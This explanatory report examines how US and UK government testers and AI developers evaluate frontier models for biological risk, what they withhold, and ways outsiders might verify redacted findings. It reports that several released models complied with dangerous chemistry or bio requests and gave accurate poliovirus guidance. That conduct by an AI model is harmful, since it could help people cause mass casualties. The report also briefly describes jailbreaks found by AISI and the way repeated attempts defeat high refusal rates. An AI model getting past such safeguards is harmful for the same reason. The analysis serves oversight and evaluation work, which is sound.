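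Officials across the government receive the findings. Developers must be receiving at least some of them too, since NIST says the agreements drive "voluntary product improvements". The administration hasn't disclosed the details of the agreements, so it's unclear what either side may publish or whether a developer needs permission to describe a government finding. The terms could affect what Californians learn, because SB 53 doesn't apply where it conflicts with a federal contract, and these agreements might count as contracts.

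### From a joint report to a pause

The US and UK institutes used to publish biological results. In November 2024 they released a joint report on their pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. The original agreements evidently allowed a government to publish biological results for a named American model.

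Another US study from that fall was never published. WIRED reported in August 2025 that participants in a red-teaming exercise backed by NIST had found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. According to WIRED's sources, officials withheld the report because they feared clashing with the incoming administration. The exercise wasn't mainly about biology, but it shows that a government, like a company, can withhold test results for reasons unrelated to the danger of publishing them.

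The current US arrangement dates from June 2026. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, sets up a classified process for assessing how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. Nondisclosure requirements apply to this access, and agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

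The order doesn't mention biological weapons, so it might not cover a model that is dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking. It still affected what the public learns about biology. A week after President Trump signed it, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to pause its public reports while the administration implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's account that officials worried about models being misused for both cyberattacks and biological weapons. The center was expected to keep testing models internally.

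Senator Ted Budd asked the White House in a letter to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argues that open findings help other researchers, and cites the center's public evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Those evaluations are weak evidence of what the center would otherwise publish about American models. DeepSeek releases its models openly, so the center could test them without promising the company anything. Budd also describes the evaluations as covering relative capability and security flaws, not biology.

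The pause was still in place in November. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, the center had stopped publishing its research, and Congress had been asking why since August. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. Some critics fear that the center's findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry. If that happened, outsiders would have no published findings to check for changes.

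In August, the White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing new models, but it has no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The companies at a meeting that month agreed to the framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) lists what the public doesn't know, including which models the framework covers, what the thresholds are and which partners get early access. The framework might deal with biology, although the order behind it doesn't.

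As of December 2026, an American developer can have the center test a model for biological risk, under an agreement the public can't read, and can submit the model to a separate classified review of its hacking ability. Neither arrangement's published terms require the government to tell the public what it found.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider is in a position to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centers check the assessments, which would preserve secrecy. The proposal is about hacking, but it would suit biological tests at least as well.

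### What the UK publishes

AISI tests models before and after release and works with companies to fix the weaknesses it finds, according to the British government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. AISI also publishes some biological findings. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was its first public analysis of trends in two years of testing.

The institute found that models now do better than PhD-level experts at answering open-ended biology questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* highlights a more important result from the institute's internal studies, that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. Models can also help design plasmids, the small loops of DNA used in genetic engineering, and might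 cut the time needed from weeks to days.

The experts in the report averaged 38% on the biology questions, and AISI says frontier models have far surpassed them. This comparison may be less impressive than it sounds, because the expert group consisted of people with PhDs "or equivalent professionals". The example given is someone with at least four years in biosecurity policy, who may know little about growing viruses.

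The report is also hard to use as a check on any one developer. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the report aggregates results from more than 30 models and shows representative subsets of a larger collection of tasks. Readers can learn from it that models in general are improving quickly, but not whether the institute agreed with a developer's claim that a particular model falls below a biological threshold.

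Still, the report is a good argument against a blanket pause on publication. It informed the public that models help novices with difficult laboratory work, and it did so without including a recipe. American officials could reply that a two-year trend is less sensitive than a finding about a model about to be released. That would justify delaying publication or leaving out model names, but not withholding everything.

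AISI's findings depend on American companies giving it access to their models, and that access came into doubt in September 2026. Just after Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna came out, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them, according to reports cited in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Its reported aim was to secure US systems first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

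That is a reason to worry about hacking, but a tester without the model can't assess its biological risk either. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Anthropic also limited the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's report on that model disclosed no outside assessment of the unpublished evidence on biological risk, so an independent British test would have been especially useful.

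The administration dropped its request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Developers can again give the institute early access. But the episode showed that one government can limit what another learns about a model, and that the public may hear of it only through the press.

### The latest American cases

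The most recent public results from the US center's work were about chemistry and came from a private partner, Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models. In October 2026, Scale released results from DualChem, a set of 600 questions it had developed with the center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested roughly 30 models. They generally got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have a harmful use.

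Scale published the scores but withheld the test data to avoid contamination. The release came more than four months into the pause, so partners can evidently still publish during it. The government chose the subject, and the partners could presumably do the same for biology.

NIST has also kept publishing on methods. On November 24 it asked for comments on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Outsiders could use guidance on uplift to judge how well a developer ran a trial, but not to learn what the government found in its own trials.

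The government's reviews of particular models have stayed private. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI kept the model in a preview with 20 partners for weeks while the government tested it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* describes this as the first time a leading American lab had released a model on the government's schedule. OpenAI waited even though the executive order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

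The government cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for release, but readers don't know what it based that decision on. CSET's *How did the government decide OpenAI’s frontier model was safe to release?* (2026), a note on a TechCrunch article of that name, describes a lack of transparency in how the government evaluates and approves models. Officials may have found no serious biological risk in GPT-5.6, found one that OpenAI then fixed, or looked mainly at hacking, and readers can't tell which from the clearance alone.

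GPT-6 Astra went through a voluntary review before its release in September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the review a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). That describes how the two sides got along, but not whether officials agreed with OpenAI's biological risk rating.

### Reading a mention of government testing

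OpenAI's August 2025 report on GPT-5 states that the American and British testers both evaluated the model's biological and chemical capabilities, but it doesn't give the results. It gives more detail on safeguards, reporting that AISI found several ways to get past the model's refusals. One of them defeated every layer of protection, and OpenAI was fixing it.

The statement about capabilities shows that there are government findings on what the model can do in biology, but a developer could write the same sentence whether the testers were reassured or alarmed. The account of the safeguards is much more informative, and more believable because it is unflattering, though OpenAI still chose what to include.

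| What the public can read | What a reader can infer | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of government testing | Almost nothing | Whether any government tested the model |
| The tester's name | The tester had some access | Whether the tests covered biology |
| The tester's name and "biological capabilities" | Government findings on biology exist | How the model did, and whether the tester agreed with the developer |
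| The developer's summary of the findings | The developer admits at least this much | What the summary leaves out |
| The tester's own report | The tester's published conclusion | What the tester agreed, or was told, to remove |

The first row deserves some caution. A developer might not mention a test because none took place, because it finished after the report came out, or because an agreement forbids mentioning it. After the events of September 2026, a missing reference to AISI could also mean that the White House had asked the developer to wait.

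### What outsiders can confirm

Governments see more than the public does. NIST says so in general terms when it describes models without safeguards, and OpenAI's GPT-5 report discloses that AISI saw unpublished information about the design of OpenAI's monitoring system and its policy on biological content. But neither government has necessarily read everything a developer redacted. For example, a tester could have spent weeks with a model and still not know how many people took part in the developer's uplift trial.

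A government's conclusions are much harder to confirm, and requests for records have had discouraging results so far. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the White House's review framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued to get it. In September 2026 the government produced 132 pages, nearly all redacted, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The pages showed that two senior technology officials were involved. Protect Democracy is continuing its lawsuit, but a request for biological test results would probably meet even more resistance, because the results could contain both hazardous details and companies' trade secrets.

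Governments could confirm a lot about their testing without releasing any biological details. For each model, a tester could state whether it ran biological tests, whether it had access to a version without safeguards, and whether it disagreed with the developer's published risk rating. Disclosing a disagreement might draw some attention to the model, but an attacker would not know which pathogen or laboratory step was involved.

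STREAM already has a place for attestations of this kind. AISI could still provide them for biological tests, but the US center would apparently need an exception to the pause.

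## What outsiders can check, and whether developers withhold the same things

Unless a government or a reviewer vouches for a biological result, a researcher has only what the developer published, which varies by company. The table compares Anthropic's uplift trial in its February 2026 Risk Report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro card, Meta's Code World Model report and xAI's Grok 4 card, with other documents noted in the cells. The Google and xAI columns describe 2025 and rely mainly on a comparison by the Future of Life Institute and the scoring by Reed and colleagues. "Not listed" means the institute's summary of a card doesn't mention the detail, which suggests but doesn't prove that the card omits it.

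| Detail | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | Unmarked omission | Published | Published by the tests' designers | Published by the designers of outside tests | Published by the tests' designers |
| Baseline | Published | Published for most tests | Unmarked omission (expert scores on the VCT) | Published (three other models) | Not listed |
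| Threshold | Published | Published | Unmarked omission (which results would count) | Published (no better than existing models) | Not listed |
| Prompting and settings | Partly published (Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025) | Partly published | Not listed | Published | Not listed |
| Example task | Unmarked omission (Claude Opus 4, 2025) | Unmarked omission (o3, 2025) | Unmarked omission, but some tests are public | Available for public tests | Available for public tests |
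| Safeguard coverage | Partly published, with marked redactions | Partly published, with a general notice that more exists | Not listed | Partly published (no attempt to train away refusals) | Partly published (refusal training, Grok 4 Fast) |

No row is the same in all five columns, so developers don't withhold the same things. The comparison is rough because it mixes years and kinds of test. Careful readers can also disagree about what a card contains. The Future of Life Institute says the Gemini 2.5 Pro card includes human and expert baselines, while Reed and colleagues found that Google compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. They may have read different versions or had different tests in mind.

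Anthropic and OpenAI are more alike in what they withhold about safeguards. Both leave out details that would help someone get around their protections, although only Anthropic marks where it has removed them. When two competitors withhold the same kind of detail, a plausible reason is that publishing it would be dangerous.

### Whether hazard explains the differences

Anthropic's Risk Report leaves out the number of people in an uplift trial and doesn't define the "± 13%" it reports. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives group sizes and clearly defined margins of error for a trial in which novices attempted the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts considered the risks of publishing and approved it. The board included a representative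 of the Frontier Model Forum, which helped fund the trial. If the board saw no danger in publishing group sizes for hands-on laboratory work, danger can hardly explain why Anthropic left out the number for a trial about written plans.

Hazard explains more of the difference in how much developers disclose about prompting. Meta published its exact settings, but Code World Model is small and anyone can download it and experiment, so secrecy would have protected very little. The developer of a stronger, closed model has a better reason to hide a prompt that raises scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, but that reason doesn't extend to the maximum length of an answer or the number of attempts.

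Some differences in what developers withhold have innocent explanations. xAI relied largely on public tests, so its readers can look up sample questions, whereas Anthropic's private test set was about biological weapons. xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, also refers readers to methods and scores published by LatchBio, an outside company. A contract may explain why OpenAI doesn't name the collaborator behind its coronavirus test. A model's capability also matters, because if it fails a dangerous task, its output contains nothing that needs to be withheld.

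Ordinary carelessness probably explains a lot of the rest. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 published results on 635 AI benchmarks, most of which presumably have nothing to do with weapons. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same thing, outsiders gave 16.6% of these settings and developers gave none.

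One would therefore expect some settings to be missing from a biological report even if the developer had no hazard to worry about and nothing to hide. This weakens the case of developers who cite danger for every gap and of critics who see each one as a cover-up.

### What a reader can do with each claim

The easiest claims to check are those that need only arithmetic. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 48.44% on TroubleshootingBench. The test has 156 questions, so 75 correct answers would give 48.08% and 76 would give 48.72%. The reported score must be an average over several runs or include partial credit, but OpenAI's description of the test mentions neither.

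The threshold for the same test is the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores, roughly the third-best, so recruiting one or two different experts could have moved it noticeably. Outsiders can use this kind of arithmetic to find a mistake or a missing fact, but not to check whether the grader marked the answers correctly.

Reports are hard to compare over time. OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it tested at launch. It also edits its system cards after publication. On September 22, for example, it corrected Astra's health scores because it had misconfigured a test. Researchers who want to compare cards should save a copy of each version.

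Comparisons are more reliable when the same outsider tests successive models in the same way. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests with OpenAI's biological content filters off. SecureBio later tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra the same way, so it could tell that the newer model's low refusal rate was a change from Sol. Comparing reports can also show that a developer has started to disclose more. The Future of Life Institute found no description of the methods or scope of the biological tests of Meta's Llama 4, but Meta later published its exact settings for Code World Model.

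A reader can sometimes rerun a test. OpenAI recently retired one in which the model designs DNA sequences that particular proteins should bind to. It used 550 tasks based on the NucleoBench benchmark and compared the model's designs with those of Ledidi, a free design program. Astra's designs beat Ledidi's on 62 of the tasks (11.27%). An outsider with access to Astra could try to repeat the test.

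If an outsider got a different result, that wouldn't prove OpenAI wrong. Reuel and colleagues found that when several organizations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% about half the time. Usually nobody tries to reproduce a result, and only one party had reported one for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs.

Outsiders can criticize the published design of a private test even if they can't run the test themselves. For example, *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi et al., 2026) describes a set of tasks in which AI agents do biosecurity-relevant work on a computer. SecureBio used this benchmark to test GPT-5.5.

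Anyone can also question a released model. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) tested four models this way in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, though on chemistry rather than biology. They measured knowledge with questions mild enough not to set off safety filters, then turned the questions into requests an attacker might make. GPT-4o got 70% to 75% of the questions right and complied with half of the dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 scored about as well on the questions but complied with less than 15% of the requests. If a released model gives dangerous answers, outsiders have found a real problem, whatever the model's report says.

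A high refusal rate is weak evidence that a model is safe. According to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026), Meta claims that its Muse Spark model refuses 98% of bioweapons requests. If every request had an independent 2% chance of being answered, someone who tried 35 times would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer. If the model answered only nearly harmless requests, an attacker might get nothing useful. Outsiders can measure the refusal rate on their own questions, but they can't learn from that which of Meta's questions the model answered.

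### Why the released model can't stand in

A released model's refusals can completely hide its abilities. SecureBio gave the DNA screening task to several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra with the same underlying model. The one with no biological safeguards scored 0.698, while all three with full safeguards refused every request. A researcher with an ordinary account would have seen only the refusals and could not have told from them whether the model was able to do the task.

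An outside researcher may not see how a model responds to ordinary users. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more for users the company flags as potentially high risk, and someone who asks hundreds of questions about pathogens could easily be flagged. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that rate limits can stop outsiders from collecting enough answers for a statistically meaningful result. Downloadable models are the exception, since a skilled researcher can try to remove the refusals.

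Readers have to take the rest on trust, including scores on private test questions, experts' ratings and most results from model versions without safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists attackers' technical bottlenecks and AI safety assessments among the key evidence on biological weapons that stays confidential, and cites this secrecy as one reason AI's real effect is unclear. A conclusion such as "below the threshold" usually combines several kinds of claims, so readers can't fully check it unless they can check each one.

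### The RAND critique

Outsiders can also produce their own evidence. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the think tank RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute the common assumption in safety assessments that making a biological weapon takes tacit knowledge, which a model can't easily put into words.

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* argues that weak benchmarks and too much faith in the importance of tacit knowledge create a false sense of security. The paper lists what makes technical projects succeed, drawing on the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed to make an explosive and on past efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses. It argues that language models can describe the things on this list. It also reports conversations with three models from 2024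 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about producing live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. It judges their guidance accurate and concludes that models could already guide a motivated user to a biological weapon.

The study shows what outsiders can do without a developer's help, because all three models were publicly available. But it tests whether the instructions are accurate, not whether a beginner could follow them. People who already know what a correct answer looks like can also steer a conversation better than a novice can. And success with an explosive is limited evidence about viruses, because the two require different skills.

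### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues tested what 153 people with little or no laboratory experience could do in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that had no safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

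The participants attempted five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They got the goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
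|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the second came close (P = 0.059). People with AI had higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That makes a modest benefit likely and a very large one unlikely. The range isn't comparable to Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, which is a ratio of grades for written plans.

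The trial's biggest weakness is that so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference to the main result.

The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified some of the work. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never showed a model a picture of their work. The models tested are now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

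The trial partly supports Brent and McKelvey. Growing cells should have been hard for people without a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Some tacit knowledge may be easier to pick up than developers assume, though perhaps more by watching than by reading. But a model's accurate instructions weren't enough for most novices to complete the whole process.

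Hong and colleagues were able to publish how far beginners got at every step of their trial partly because the virus was harmless. A developer that uses harmless stand-ins in its own trials could publish much more than one that uses real pathogens.

### The selective redaction argument

A developer normally decides what to withhold after seeing the results. It could publish the reassuring evidence and withhold the rest as hazardous, so that the report looks more reassuring than the full evidence. Outsiders could usually count silence against a company, since one with good evidence would want to show it. That inference is weaker here because an honest developer would also withhold findings that are dangerous to publish.

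OpenAI's exercise with two pandemic experts shows why critics worry. In the passage that Turner quotes, OpenAI reports only the experts' reassuring verdict on novel threats. The experts also tried to get sensitive information about existing threats, but OpenAI doesn't say there whether they succeeded. That result may be just as reassuring, and OpenAI could have reported it in one sentence without naming any threat.

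Defenders of broad redaction reply that hazards differ, so different practices don't prove bad faith. A detail that is harmless in a report on a weak model might help an attacker who has a strong one. A company may also know about a danger that its critics haven't thought of. Defenders add that a developer should withhold a detail if it isn't sure the detail is safe, because publication can't be undone.

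The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold a pathogen's name or a laboratory step, but not a headcount or a margin of error. A developer that is too unsure to publish its evidence also shouldn't be very confident that its model is safe. According to the system card for OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the company treated the product as High capability in biology and strengthened its safeguards because it was uncertain about the risk, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

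There is little evidence that developers redact selectively on purpose. Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers had been missing for 11 months, and OpenAI lets SecureBio publish unflattering results. But developers could do it unintentionally, because people who believe their model is safe may more readily judge an awkward result too hazardous to publish than a comforting one. A developer could guard against this by publishing, before it runs a test, a list of the kinds of results it will withhold.

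### Fingerprints

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct a long report from its hash. A developer could publish the hash of its unredacted report on the day of release, and a regulator or court that later obtained the report could recompute the hash to confirm that it had the original. This would be useful under SB 53, which requires developers to keep what they redact for five years but doesn't provide a way to tell whether the stored text has changed.

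A fingerprint proves that a particular text existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since, but not that the text is true or complete, or that the redactions were fair. A developer that left a bad result out of its internal report would still get a valid fingerprint. Readers without the file can't learn anything about its contents from the fingerprint.

Separate fingerprints for each paragraph would let a developer later release one paragraph and prove that it was in the original. The developer would need to add secret random characters to short passages before computing their fingerprints. Otherwise, an attacker who suspected that a redaction hid a pathogen's name could compute the fingerprint of every likely name and look for a match.

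No developer appears to publish fingerprints of its biological reports. The closest practice is in the Hong trial, where the researchers registered their plan before participants began. An independent statistician then assigned people to groups using numbers drawn at preregistered times from NIST's public random number service, so an auditor can check that nobody chose who got the AI. The researchers disclosed that after the trial ended, but before they knew who was in which group, they relaxed the criterion for producing the virus. Registering the plan makes such changes much harder to hide.

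A more ambitious option is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove a statement about hidden data without revealing the data. A developer could in principle use one to prove that its private grades add up to the published score. Charnock and colleagues think such tools still need to become more efficient and less burdensome before people can rely on them at scale. The proof would also cover only the calculation, so a score based on bad grading would still pass.

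### Labels and yes-or-no attestations

Standard labels for redactions would help readers who will never see the full report. Each label could give the kind of detail removed, the reason, the approximate length, and which outsiders have read the removed text. It could also show whether that text supports or weakens the report's conclusion. The sample redactions by McCaslin and colleagues already include some of this information.

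A fixed form would also expose unmarked omissions, because a blank next to "number of participants" is easy to notice. Reuel and colleagues have built a similar system for ordinary benchmarks. It flags missing settings automatically and accepts incomplete entries, which is useful because the typical benchmark has only about 11% of the documentation they look for.

A redaction label shows only that the developer says it removed something and gave a reason. A company that wanted to hide an embarrassing result could label it "public safety", and readers could not tell from the label whether the hazard was real.

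A yes-or-no attestation reveals one fact about the hidden evidence. Bowen and colleagues want companies to disclose, at a minimum, whether a model exceeds dangerous capability thresholds set in advance. This gives an attacker very little information, and it puts a named party on record in case the evidence comes out later.

But a "no" doesn't show how close the model came to the threshold. A model that scores 0.79 against a threshold of 0.80 gets the same answer as one that scores 0.10. Anthropic's uplift trial would have produced a "no", even though the published range included the threshold. Asking whether the threshold lies within the margin of error would fix much of this. An attestation is also worth much less if it comes only from the developer.

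### Tiered access

Tiered access goes furthest, because someone outside the company can examine the evidence itself. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels:

- At the lowest, evaluators can question the model but get minimal information about it.
- At the middle level, they see some of the model's internal workings and get substantial information.
- At the highest, they have full access to the model, can retrain it, and get comprehensive information.

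Charnock and colleagues suggest the lowest level for minor updates and the highest for large jumps in capability or when the decision to release a model depends on the results.

To check a redacted report, an evaluator needs the developer's internal results and methods more than access to the model. The higher levels of access can include this information.

Evaluators also need time. SecureBio had access to the pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for one week, from April 2 to 9, 2026. According to Charnock and colleagues, the UK's AISI and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week may be enough to run existing tests, but it leaves little time to design new ones or investigate a strange result.

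Giving evaluators more access brings more risk. An evaluator could leak a way around the safeguards, misuse a model that never refuses, or carry one company's secrets to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms. That seems right for a few carefully chosen evaluators, but the risks would be harder to manage with hundreds.

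Tiered access proves that a particular person could examine particular evidence, but not that they understood it or that the company showed them everything. The public still has to trust that person's account, as it does with private reviews. If each reviewer published the fingerprint of the file they had read, anyone could check whether the company had given the same report to the reviewer and the regulator.
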